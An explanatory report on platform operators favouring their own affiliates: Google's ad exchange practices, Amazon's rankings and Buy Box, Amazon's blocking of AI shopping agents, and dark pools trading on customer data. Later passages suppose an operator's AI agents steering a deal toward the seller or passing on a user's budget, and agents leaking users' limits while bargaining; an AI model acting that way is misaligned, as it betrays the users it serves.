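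### What the buying tools did

Google could also influence AdX auctions from the buying side. Paparo recalls that AdWords used to enter two bids in the same auction, which raised the price its own advertisers paid and helped support the young exchange. Suppose two AdWords advertisers bid $10 and $8, and the highest bid from any other tool is $5. The $10 bidder pays $5 if AdWords enters only that bid, but $8 if it enters both.

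Unlike a phantom bid, the $8 bid is real, and the second advertiser might well want to compete. But the same agent represents both advertisers, and its owner also collects a fee on the higher price.

Texas and other states alleged in a December 2020 suit that Project Bernanke reversed this arrangement. From 2013, they said, Google Ads lowered or withheld the second bid, kept charging the winner as if that bid had counted, and put the difference into a pool. Google Ads then allegedly used the pool to raise its bids in other auctions it would otherwise have lost.

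In the example, withholding the $8 bid cuts the publisher's payment from $8 to $5. Google Ads still charges the winner $8 and puts the $3 difference in the pool. In each of the next three auctions, the best Google Ads advertiser offers $6 and an advertiser using a rival tool offers $7. Each time, Google Ads raises its bid above $7, wins at a price of $7, charges its advertiser $6 and covers the other $1 from the pool.

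Ignoring fees, publishers receive a total of $26 for the four spaces with or without the scheme, so an auditor who checked only that total would find nothing wrong. But the publisher of the first page loses $3, and the publishers of the other three gain $1 each. The rival tool loses all three sales it would have won, and each of those spaces goes to an advertiser who values it less.

Bernanke is less well established than the other practices. The account here relies on the states' allegations, and neither Digiday nor PPC Land lists Bernanke among the practices in the Commission's decision.

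Project Poirot, launched in 2017, changed how DV360 bid on other companies' exchanges. The Commission found that DV360 systematically lowered its bids there and steered demand towards AdX. Index Exchange, a rival that sued Google in November 2025, alleges that the cuts reached 90% while DV360 sent full-price bids to AdX. The publisher Dotdash Meredith alleges in a separate suit that Poirot reduced the revenue of exchanges using header bidding by 20% to 30%, compared with 1.9% for Google's own display platform.

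Google had a defensible reason for lowering some bids. Some exchanges had quietly moved to first-price or nearly first-price rules, which call for lower bids than the second-price rules AdX still used. A buying tool with no exchange of its own might therefore also have bid less on those exchanges than on AdX.

Court filings that PPC Land cites suggest a different purpose, describing an aim to "dry out" header bidding and bring demand back to AdX. The size of the cuts also matters, because an advertiser's agent should lower a bid only as far as the advertiser benefits. A bid of $0.40 for a space worth $4 would save money only in the rare cases where it won.

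### Removing the publishers' defence

Publishers could counter AdX by setting a higher price floor, or minimum bid, for it than for other exchanges. In 2019, Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which required publishers using DFP to apply the same floors to all exchanges and buying tools.

Suppose AdX offers a publisher $2.80 and a rival exchange offers $2.50. If the publisher has set floors of $3 for AdX and $2 for the rival, it sells to the rival unless AdX's bidder raises its offer to $3. With a common floor of $2, AdX wins with $2.80.

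In this sale, the common floor may earn the publisher $0.30 more. Google could fairly point out that a separate floor sometimes makes a publisher turn down the best offer. But the higher floor could also make AdX's bidders pay more in future, and it kept some business with rival exchanges, which publishers depended on for bargaining power. Publishers were better placed than Google to decide whether these benefits were worth an occasional lost sale.

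Google presented the change as a simplification that accompanied its move to first-price auctions. Brinkema found that the rules increased the impressions AdX won and its revenue, and reduced both for other exchanges. The Commission also found that the rules reinforced AdX's position.

### Where the rulings agree and differ

The two authorities reached similar conclusions about Google's conduct, but they defined its market power differently.

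| Part of the chain | US court, April 2025 | European Commission, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher ad servers | Illegal monopoly | Abuse of a dominant position |
| Ad exchanges | Illegal monopoly | AdX's share put at 60–70%; the abuses favoured AdX |
| Advertisers' tools | Government failed to prove a monopoly in advertiser ad networks | Abuse of a dominant position in buying tools for the open web |

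In a statement quoted in AdExchanger's *Google is found guilty of operating an ad tech monopoly* (2025), Google said the American court had found that its advertiser tools and its acquisitions, such as DoubleClick, did not harm competition. This overstates the ruling on the advertiser tools. The government failed to prove its case about a particular market for ad networks, which does not show that Google Ads did no harm. The European findings on Google Ads and DV360 concern a differently defined market, so they do not contradict Brinkema's ruling.

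More broadly, Google argued that one company can do these jobs better than several can. It said that integrated tools are faster and cheaper, that they help keep out fraud and unsafe advertisements, and that rivals remain free to build their own. It also argued that antitrust law does not generally require a company to share its technology with competitors, and that advertisers and publishers are two sides of a single market, in which Google faces many more rivals.

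Brinkema rejected the argument for a single market, because a publisher that needs an ad server cannot use an exchange or a buying tool instead. She also did not accept that the case was about a refusal to help competitors, since Google had restricted what its own customers could do. Publishers had to use DFP to get live bids from AdX, and could not set the price floors they wanted when they used it. She did not accept that the benefits Google claimed for integration justified these restrictions.

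Her ruling is compatible with the argument that integration can be efficient. A shared fraud-detection system might well protect advertisers, but it does not require DFP to show AdX a rival's bid. Faster connections between Google's tools would not require a ban on separate price floors either.

The European Commission found that Google had intentionally used its role serving both ad buyers and sellers to favour its own exchange, AdX. Google replied that there was "nothing anticompetitive in providing services for ad buyers and sellers", as MLex reports, but the Commission also objected to how Google had used that role. It told Google to end its conflicts of interest along the whole ad tech chain, so it might not consider a promise to stop particular practices enough.

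Google asked the EU's courts to annul the decision in January 2026, and the Commission has not yet decided on a remedy. In September 2026, Brinkema ordered changes to Google's conduct but refused to make it sell AdX or DFP.

The remedies order left her findings of liability intact, and private claimants are using them in their own lawsuits. Index Exchange is suing in the same Virginia court on a single claim of monopolisation, and Teads is suing in the Southern District of New York on seven counts. Both cases were continuing in early September 2026, according to PPC Land, so their figures for Poirot and for lost impressions remain allegations. In Europe, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, claimants can rely on the Commission's decision in national courts as binding proof of the illegal conduct. They must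 still prove their losses.

### Hidden rules and their replacements

Most of these practices were hard to notice from outside. A publisher could see that AdX won often, but not whether AdX had known the best rival offer or had changed its fee to beat it. Poirot was even harder to recognise. When DV360 lowered its bids on another exchange, that exchange brought in less money, so a publisher comparing results might reasonably conclude that AdX was the better product.

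Google announced Unified Pricing Rules, but disclosure did little to protect publishers because most of them already depended on DFP and on the demand that came through AdX. An automated operator with that much power over its customers can favour an affiliate through published rules as well as hidden ones.

The practices also followed one another. Header bidding weakened the advantage of First Look, but DFP's handling of the new bids gave AdX a last look at them. Dynamic revenue sharing then made seeing those bids more valuable. Google ended Last Look when it moved to first-price auctions in 2019, and in the same overhaul it stopped publishers from setting separate price floors. It had also invited rival exchanges to compete inside its own system through Open Bidding, but the Commission found that this preserved AdX's advantages.

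A ban on one feature may therefore achieve little if the operator can write another with the same result. In its proposal to the Virginia court, Google (2025) offered not to recreate the "auction effects" known as First Look and Last Look. A ban on effects is harder to evade than a ban on named software, but this one alone would not have covered Poirot, which changed the bids DV360 sent to the auction rather than the auction itself.

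## Ranking, default choice and admission on Amazon and Google Search

Google's advertising exchange favoured Google's own tools through bids, fees and price floors that few outsiders could see. The operator of a shop or search engine can disadvantage an outsider more simply, by listing its offer further down the page, choosing another seller as the default, or refusing to let it take part. Refusal restricts shoppers more than a low ranking does, because they can still scroll down to a low-ranked product but cannot buy from the shop through an agent it has blocked.

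The evidence on rankings and default sellers comes from conventional software. The disputes over admission concern AI agents that people already use.

### Amazon's brands in Amazon's search results

Amazon sells many products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and decides where they appear in its search results. A high position is, by itself, weak evidence that Amazon favors its own products. Suppose Amazon's batteries appear third on average and rival batteries fifteenth. If Amazon's batteries also cost 30% less and sell faster, a neutral ranking would put them near the top too, and shoppers would benefit.

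Researchers compare Amazon's brands with products that look similar on price, ratings and other visible features. This can overstate or understate favouritism. Amazon has data that researchers lack, such as how often customers return a product, and these data might justify a higher position. But a product that Amazon has favoured for years will also have gathered more sales and reviews, so a study that adjusts for reviews may count the results of past favouritism as quality.

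Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension installed by volunteers to record what real shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products, and their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. For example, if sponsored products ranked ten places higher than similar products, Amazon's brands would rank three to six places higher.

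*Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021), an investigation for the news organisation The Markup, collected the results of 3,492 popular searches. Whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive was enough on its own to predict, about 70% of the time, whether it came first. Some of these brands and exclusives may have come first because they sold best, but outsiders cannot check this because Amazon does not publish sales figures for each product.

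*Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) found that Amazon's brands ranked 24 positions higher on average than other products with similar basic characteristics, a bigger advantage than 142 other popular brands had. In September 2023, the EU named Amazon as one of the companies subject to its new ban on self-preferencing. Shortly afterwards, the advantage of Amazon's brands fell from about 50 positions to about 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. Product quality is a less likely explanation for this change than for a constant difference in rank.

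Amazon's products probably did not get much worse within a few months, so the fall suggests that Amazon had chosen to give them at least part of their earlier advantage. The fall is weaker evidence about the 20 positions that remained, which might reflect favouritism or merit. Amazon was also dropping many of its house brands in 2023, which may have changed the mix of products in the comparison.

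Amazon's brands can also gain prominence through advertising. In *When the Umpire Is Also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) studied the related products that Amazon recommends to someone looking at an item. The sponsored recommendations favoured Amazon's brands significantly more than the unpaid ones did. Amazon's brands pay their own parent company for the sponsored slots, so, like the affiliate in the auction model, they can afford to bid more than an outsider would.

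*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) found almost no favouritism in three of Amazon's national marketplaces. It measured how visible each offer was across the whole platform, whereas most earlier work had looked at positions in particular searches. Both kinds of result could be right, because Amazon might put its own product first when someone types "batteries" but give it no unusual visibility over thousands of narrower searches. A rival battery maker that depends on the popular search would still lose sales, so the choice of searches can determine whether a study finds a problem.

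### How Google ranked its own services

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for showing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results while its algorithms demoted rival services. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

After the 2017 decision, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its box of product advertisements. According to PPC Land, retailers currently cannot bid for these places directly and must submit their products to a comparison service, which bids and pays Google for each click. Google's own comparison service, Google Shopping, bids in the same auctions, so Google again both runs the market and competes in it.

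On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google a further €460 million, this time under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's rules for the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google put its own services at the top of the page or gave them enhanced visuals and filters, and did not give similar services from other companies the same prominence. (The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store.)

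The decision covers nine services: product offers, flights, trains, lodging, places, Google Maps, translation, sports information and games. For each one, the Commission had to establish that Google's service was distinct from search itself, that Google Search also ranked similar services from other companies, and that Google treated its own more favourably.

Much of the argument was about whether these services were distinct from search. The DMA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Google's hotel box also has a map, a calendar and filters, and people can use it to compare offers before booking. Google wrote its solitaire game itself rather than finding it on a website, and its sports results come mainly from data it licenses from selected suppliers. The Commission concluded that none of these was simply a search result.

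Google replied that a search result can take any form, including a direct answer, and that searching "all websites" is a minimum requirement for a search engine, not a limit on what the engine may display. It argued that a rival's service is similar only if people would use it as an alternative, and that the Commission needed evidence of how people behave. It also said the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users.

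The Commission accepted that search results can take any form, but it judged each service by the tasks it performs and did not rely on user surveys. It also held that the DMA does not require proof of harm. Google had required some rivals to become its business partners before they could appear with equal prominence. The Commission did not count this as equal treatment, because it turned competitors into suppliers of Google's own service.

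These findings are good evidence that Google displayed its own services more prominently, but weaker evidence that users ended up with worse services. The Commission had to show only that a rival's hotel service did a similar job to Google's, not that it was as good. The ban therefore covers more than self-preferencing in the strict sense, which means favoring one's own offer over an equally good one. Proving equal quality for every service would make decisions take far longer, and this one already took 28 months from the day the ban began to apply to Google.

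The fine is about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, against a legal maximum of 10%. The order to change the results page probably matters more. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the special prominence of its own services. It had 60 days from notification to do so, or it could face daily penalties. The Commission described the changes Google was testing for shopping, hotels and flights as substantial progress, and was still assessing those for shopping advertisements and sports. PPC Land reports that Google was considering an appeal.

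The decision does not cover AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages) or AI Mode (Google's conversational search). The Commission says Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to both, and that discussions continue. According to PPC Land, the reasoning could apply to them, especially where an answer draws on licensed data. Equal prominence would be harder to define, though. A list of hotels can give two booking services boxes of the same size, but an AI-written answer may recommend one hotel in one sentence, with one booking link.

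### Choosing the default seller

Several sellers often offer the same item on Amazon. Amazon puts their offers on one product page and selects one for the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. A customer who wants another seller has to open a separate list. Being the default therefore matters more to a seller than its place in a ranking, because the other offers do not appear beside the default on equal terms.

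Amazon's own retail business competes for the Buy Box with independent sellers, some of which pay Amazon to store and ship their goods while others ship their own. Sellers that buy Amazon's delivery services also count as affiliates, because Amazon earns more from them.

Dash and colleagues studied Amazon's sites in India, the United States, Germany and France in *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024). When they showed people the competing offers, people often chose a different one from Amazon's default. They also found that Amazon didn't evaluate all sellers' performance the same way, which could make sellers tied to Amazon look better than their actual record. When people saw corrected figures, their preference for those sellers fell by almost half.

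*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test which sellers language models would pick. Each model chose among the sellers of a product, either with no stated priority or with an instruction to focus on price or delivery time. Even without a stated priority, the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's Buy Box algorithm did. That algorithm heavily favoured offers that Amazon sold or shipped, so the models often picked a different seller.

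The models also responded to instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model from OpenAI, chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time when the prompt stated no priority and 70% of the time when it put price first. With an instruction to favour speed, it chose the fastest offer 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. A customer who cares mainly about price could therefore tell an agent to prioritise it, whereas the Buy Box selects one offer without letting the customer state a priority.

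The models' choices in this comparison are not necessarily correct. The models were small and have since been overtaken by newer ones, and they disagreed about how much price and ratings should count. Amazon may also know which sellers deliver late or send faulty goods, and its delivery network may well deserve some extra weight. But people and language models choosing among the same offers both departed from Amazon's default. Amazon has records that could show whether reliability explains the difference.

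Amazon would still have some influence over an independent agent. If Amazon presents some sellers' records too favourably, an agent that gives weight to ratings will repeat the error. Language models can also favour some shops over others. When Khan and colleagues attached the names of different online shops to product descriptions in a separate test, the models picked Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Using a shop's reputation this way is sensible, but it could also lead an agent to favour Amazon because its name is familiar. In a test with news articles, telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to change their choices.

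In December 2022, Amazon committed to the European Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box winner, and that it would display a second offer when one differed enough on price or delivery.

The Buy Box is central to the antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states brought against Amazon in September 2023. According to the FTC, nearly 98% of Amazon purchases go through the Buy Box. The FTC alleges that Amazon may take the Buy Box away from a seller it finds offering a lower price on another website. The seller then has a reason to raise its price elsewhere, so Amazon's choice of default could affect what people pay in other shops.

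The FTC also alleges that Amazon in effect makes sellers buy its delivery service if they want their goods to qualify for Prime, its subscription programme, and that it ranks its own products above others it knows are better. Amazon answers that any shop would decline to promote a bad deal, and that its practices have kept prices low. Its point about bad deals has some merit, since a customer gains nothing from a default offer that costs more than the same seller charges elsewhere. The two sides disagree about whether sellers respond to Amazon's refusal to promote such offers by cutting their prices on Amazon or by raising them everywhere else.

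Judge John Chun let most of the case go ahead in 2024. He separated the question of whether Amazon broke the law from that of remedies. He set the trial for February 2027, and until then the FTC's claims remain allegations.

### Amazon shuts out Muse

A seller that loses the Buy Box can still make some sales, but Amazon can also refuse access altogether, as it did in September 2026 with Muse, the AI agent that Meta had just launched. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions of use that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

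Amazon's stated reasons were that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also said that Muse collected account data and bypassed the personalised parts of the site's shopping pages, so that customers saw products that were not based on their own history.

These objections differ in strength. A shop that cannot recognise an agent will find it harder to tell a customer's assistant from a thief with a stolen password, but Meta could solve this by making Muse identify itself. Meta had already said that Muse keeps the details users share, including passwords, in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Even if that is true, Amazon's worry about passwords is reasonable, because a break-in at Meta could expose the stored details.

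The complaint about personalisation is less convincing as a defence of customers, who chose to send an agent and can stop using it if they dislike the results. It relates more closely to Amazon's commercial interest, because an agent that goes straight to a product gives its user less reason to look at advertisements. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue, and that it is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

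Meanwhile, Amazon's own agent was buying from other retailers' websites through Buy for Me. Amazon's spokesperson said that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. That principle could cover both cases, although the contrast looks like a double standard. Brands can opt out of Buy for Me, and Amazon had in effect tried to opt out of Muse.

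But the two refusals have different effects. A small brand that leaves Buy for Me loses some orders, and Amazon's customers hardly notice. When Amazon refuses Muse, it makes a rival agent much less useful to anyone who shops at Amazon, while Alexa for Shopping remains available in the store. A rule that looks the same for everyone can therefore protect a large operator's affiliate.

*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, weighed the risks differently and welcomed Muse. Goswami expects retailers such as Amazon to resist agents because these retailers want human attention that they can sell to advertisers. Shopify and Amazon run different systems, so Shopify's decision doesn't prove that Amazon's security concerns are a pretext. A better test would be whether Amazon admits a rival agent that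 identifies itself and handles passwords safely.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a similar agent in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for somebody and by refusing to stop when Amazon asked.

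Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorisation, and she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon until the case was over. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order about a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

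On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The main law in question, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability, as *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

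The result depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

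Muse may not get the same protection. TechSpot describes it as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a computer under Meta's control would contact Amazon. A court could still decide that the user is responsible, but it could not simply copy the reasoning about Comet. The judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents.

The ruling also did not give Perplexity a right to enter Amazon's store. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can still argue that customers who send an agent are breaking their contract, and computer fraud law does not require it to make its pages work with anyone's software. Admission could thus come to depend on a private contract whose terms the operator writes.

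MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider the August opinion. Judge Milan Smith wrote in that opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

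### Who decides whether a customer may use an agent

eBay has also used its terms to keep agents out. Its user agreement, as revised with effect from February 2026, forbids "buy-for-me" agents, bots that run on language models and any other automated system that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission in advance. eBay has a different stake from Amazon's, because it sells little of its own and cannot gain much by protecting a retail business. It does sell advertising on its pages, though, and a requirement for permission lets it decide which agents compete for its customers.

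Such bans raise the question of whether people may have software do what they are allowed to do by hand, which ordinary account rules seldom address. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, warns that if websites can ban agents simply by writing a rule, people may unknowingly break contracts whenever they use an agent. But he also thinks website operators need some power to turn away hostile software, and he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

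Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a limited right for account holders to authorise an agent to do what their account already permits, and to withdraw that permission at any time. The agent would act in the user's name and could do only what the user could do by hand. The right would not cover collecting data at will, defeating security checks or ignoring request limits. It would also give an AI company no right to enter a shop unless a customer had sent its agent there.

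Part of their argument is that a shop's power to block agents can discourage developers from investing in them. Suppose a developer must spend $6 million to make its agent work well in a particular shop, and the improvement will be worth $10 million. If the shop can block the agent after the developer has spent the money, it can demand half of the $10 million in return for access. The developer would be left with $5 million, less than it spent. Expecting this, the developer doesn't invest, and customers lose a service worth more than it would have cost.

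An unlimited right to use agents would create a different problem. An agent's developer would gain from faster and bolder automation, but other people would bear some of the harm, such as heavier loads on the shop's servers, more fraud, or leaks of private data. The developer would therefore spend too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A shop could not turn away a certified agent merely because it was software, but it could refuse one that had no certificate or had broken the certificate's conditions. Those conditions would include clear authorisation from the user, auditable records, and limits on data collection and the number of requests.

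Zhang and Xu support the proposal with a theoretical model and simulations, in which certification reduces the losses that arise when either the platform or the user has complete control. They chose the simulations' values to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from Amazon's business, so the results cannot show how much certification would help Amazon shoppers. The best rule may also vary between markets, because a shopping agent mostly handles its user's own choices, while an agent inside a messaging service can read messages from other people who never agreed to that.

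Certification would address Amazon's stronger objections to Muse. If Muse does hide its identity, it would probably fail certification, and Amazon could keep blocking it. If Meta corrected that and handled passwords safely, Amazon would need a reason to block Muse other than wanting to keep customers looking at its own pages. An operator with its own shopping agent could set conditions that only its own agent could easily meet, so someone else would have to issue the certificates.

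## How operators use the private information of other participants

An operator that excludes rival agents from its market also keeps the market's records to itself. Amazon knows every seller's sales and what shoppers searched for but failed to find, while a seller knows only its own sales. An auctioneer sees the losing bids, and a stock-trading venue sees how many shares a customer still wants to buy. The operator needs most of this information to run the market, but an affiliate could also profit from it.

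A shopping agent can give a marketplace operator information that customers used to keep to themselves. Browsing for headphones reveals which ones a customer looked at, but a customer who asks an agent to find headphones may also state a budget and mention a flight on Friday. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that agents can compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay. Agents can also infer things the user never mentioned, such as financial distress.

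### What a buyer's limit is worth

Suppose an item costs a seller $60. The seller knows only that the most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100. If the seller can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the most profitable price is $80. Half of all buyers accept, so the seller earns an average of $10 per buyer. A buyer who would have paid up to $90 pays $80 and is $10 better off.

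If the operator tells the seller each buyer's limit, the seller can ask a buyer with a $90 limit for just under $90, leaving that buyer almost no gain. Averaged across all buyers, the seller's profit doubles to nearly $20, while the buyer's gain falls from $5 to almost nothing. More sales take place, because a buyer with a $70 limit now gets an offer they can accept, but the seller keeps nearly all the benefit.

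Knowing a buyer's reasons can help a seller as much as knowing the most the buyer could pay. A buyer who could pay $90 will still refuse to pay $89 if another shop charges $75. But a seller who knows that the buyer needs the item before Friday, and that the other shop cannot deliver by then, can ask for $89 with more confidence.

An operator whose agents bargain for both sides, as Anthropic's Claude models did in Project Deal, could know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. If those were $60 and $90, the operator could favour the seller by settling on $85. The buyer would still pay less than their limit and would have no obvious reason to complain.

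### Two trading venues that secretly traded with their customers

Some of the clearest evidence that operators misuse private information comes from conventional finance. When an investor wants to buy 500,000 shares, other traders may notice, buy first and push up the price. Dark pools are private trading venues that hide orders to prevent this.

Pipeline Trading opened a dark pool in 2004 and advertised it as a refuge from "predators". Customers expected to trade mostly with one another. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), a company that Pipeline owned took part in about 80% of the trading volume up to the end of 2009. Pipeline renamed this company to obscure the connection.

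When a customer placed an order, Pipeline lit up the stock's symbol on other customers' screens without revealing whether the customer was buying or selling. The affiliate tried to guess which, traded in the same direction elsewhere, and then filled the customer's order. Pipeline helped it in several ways:

- It gave the affiliate a data feed of when each symbol lit up and went dark, along with some price information. It refused the same connection to at least one customer, for fear that the customer would use it to game the system.
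- It told the affiliate the exact range of a random delay designed to confuse predators.
- Executives sometimes described recent orders to the affiliate, for example as coming from "a dealer" or an "aggressive" customer.
- Until May 2006 the main designer of the dark pool also managed the affiliate, and he could see customers' identities and orders, generally after the trades.

Pipeline recognised the conflict and paid the affiliate's traders bonuses for giving customers good prices. But it judged each price against the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after. If the affiliate's buying had pushed a share from $20.00 to $20.10 half an hour before the trade, a sale to the customer at $20.10 would have looked fair. When the SEC measured from the moment customers placed their orders, it found that they got worse prices from the affiliate than from one another,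 although other factors may have caused much of the difference.

The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on trading in its first three years, which Pipeline treated as a marketing cost, and by the end of 2010 it had cost more to run than it had earned. An unprofitable affiliate can still be useful to an operator that wants its market to look busy.

The SEC did not say in its order what prompted the investigation. Pipeline had first named the affiliate in a regulatory filing in March 2010, more than five years after the dark pool opened. The company paid a $1 million penalty, and its chief executive and chairman paid $100,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

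ITG, a broker with a dark pool called POSIT, gave its own traders more direct access to customers' information. ITG advertised that it traded only on behalf of customers, but in April 2010 it began live trading at a secret desk called Project Omega. The SEC (2015) found that Omega used live feeds of customers' orders and trades until December 2010.

In the SEC's example, the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest asking price is $10.02. When Omega sees that a customer wants to buy, it buys at $10.00 on a public market and sells to the customer in POSIT at $10.02. Omega's team knew how ITG's software would route the order because most of them had worked on that software. They also made sure the chosen customers' orders were set to accept $10.02 instead of the $10.01 midpoint.

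ITG's compliance department had twice forbidden this access in writing. But the executive who ran Omega was still responsible for POSIT and for customers' trading software, and he misled the department about what Omega was doing. Senior managers found out in December 2010, after the chief executive requested information for a board presentation and the Omega executive admitted using the order feed.

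ITG suspended Omega but let it restart before the end of the month, without the direct feeds and with the same executive in charge. His team could still identify customers, choose which to trade with, and have those customers' orders set to pay the full price. This continued until July 2011, when ITG dismissed him and closed the desk. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, including an $18 million penalty that was almost nine times Omega's revenue.

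### Amazon and its sellers' data

A marketplace's own retail business can use sellers' data at a slower pace. If an independent seller tries 20 kitchen gadgets and one sells well, Amazon can see which one and stock something similar without paying for the 19 failures.

In July 2019, the European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon's use of marketplace sellers' non-public data. According to *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022), the Commission reached a preliminary view in November 2020 that Amazon relied on this data to calibrate its retail decisions, and that this distorted competition. The case ended in December 2022 when Amazon promised not to use such data in its competing retail business, so the Commission never reached a final finding that Amazon had broken the law.

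The promise on data lasts five years, as the law firm Willkie (2022) notes, so as of December 2026 it is binding for about another year. The Digital Markets Act contains a similar ban with no end date.

There seems to be no public, independent assessment of whether Amazon's commitments to the EU have changed its retail decisions. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and EUbusiness reports that a breach could cost Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments* that sellers could also report suspected breaches. But although sellers can see that Amazon has launched a similar product, they can't see what its managers looked at beforehand.

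### How an AI agent could pass on what it knows

Pipeline's affiliate had to guess whether a customer was buying, but a user tells a shopping agent this directly. If the agent's operator also sets prices or rankings, the user's instructions could reach that part of the business through shared memory, training or reports to staff.

Shared memory gives operators the most direct way to use a customer's private information. The agent stores the customer's budget, and another part of the operator's system reads it when choosing what to display. This can be helpful, since someone with $90 to spend does not want to see headphones that cost $200. But the ranking system can also use the budget to put an $89 pair ahead of an equally suitable $70 pair. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents retain information across sessions, tools and platforms, so privacy protections designed around separate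 apps are no longer enough. The common technical standards for connecting agents to other services do not restrict commercial use of the data agents collect.

Operators can also use private information indirectly, by training models on interaction logs. A pricing model trained on past conversations might learn that people who need a birthday present within two days will accept higher prices. It could then charge the next such customer more without looking up anybody's record. Deleting one person's conversation after training would probably leave the pattern in place, and access logs for customer files would not reveal the problem.

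Reports can carry information to the operator's staff even if the AI systems are separate. A weekly summary might show Amazon's retail managers that most people looking for a certain coffee machine will not pay more than $150. The managers could use that figure to set Amazon's own price, even if the summary named no customers. Conventional firms have leaked information through reports. In 2018 ITG agreed to pay $12 million to settle further charges. The SEC (2018) cited daily "Top 100" reports as one way the firm had improperly disclosed clients' confidential trading information.

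The evidence for these routes in AI systems is much weaker than the evidence about dark pools. The way AI systems work makes the routes plausible, but it does not show how often operators use them.

An agent might also reveal its user's limit to the other side while bargaining. This could cost the user just as much, but it can happen even when the market's operator has no stake in the sale. An experiment in which agents gave away their users' limits would therefore show that the agents were careless or easily manipulated, not that an operator had misused private instructions.

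### Why a ban on misuse is hard to enforce

Regulators cannot simply forbid an operator to see the data. Amazon has to know what sellers have sold in order to pay them, catch fraud and plan warehouse space. At ITG, the software that gave Omega its order feed was an ordinary tool for the sales and support teams. At least 140 employees and at least three interns had access to confidential information about POSIT's customers. The SEC found that ITG had given far too many people access, but even a properly run dark pool needs some staff who can see the orders.

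Regulators may restrict how a company uses other participants' private data. In November 2023, Amazon promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it would not use sellers' non-public data for its own retail operations that compete with them. To prove a breach, an investigator has to work out why somebody made a decision. If Amazon cuts the price of its kettle just as a rival's kettle starts to sell well, a manager may have looked at the rival's non-public sales data, seen its public reviews, or wanted to clear old stock.

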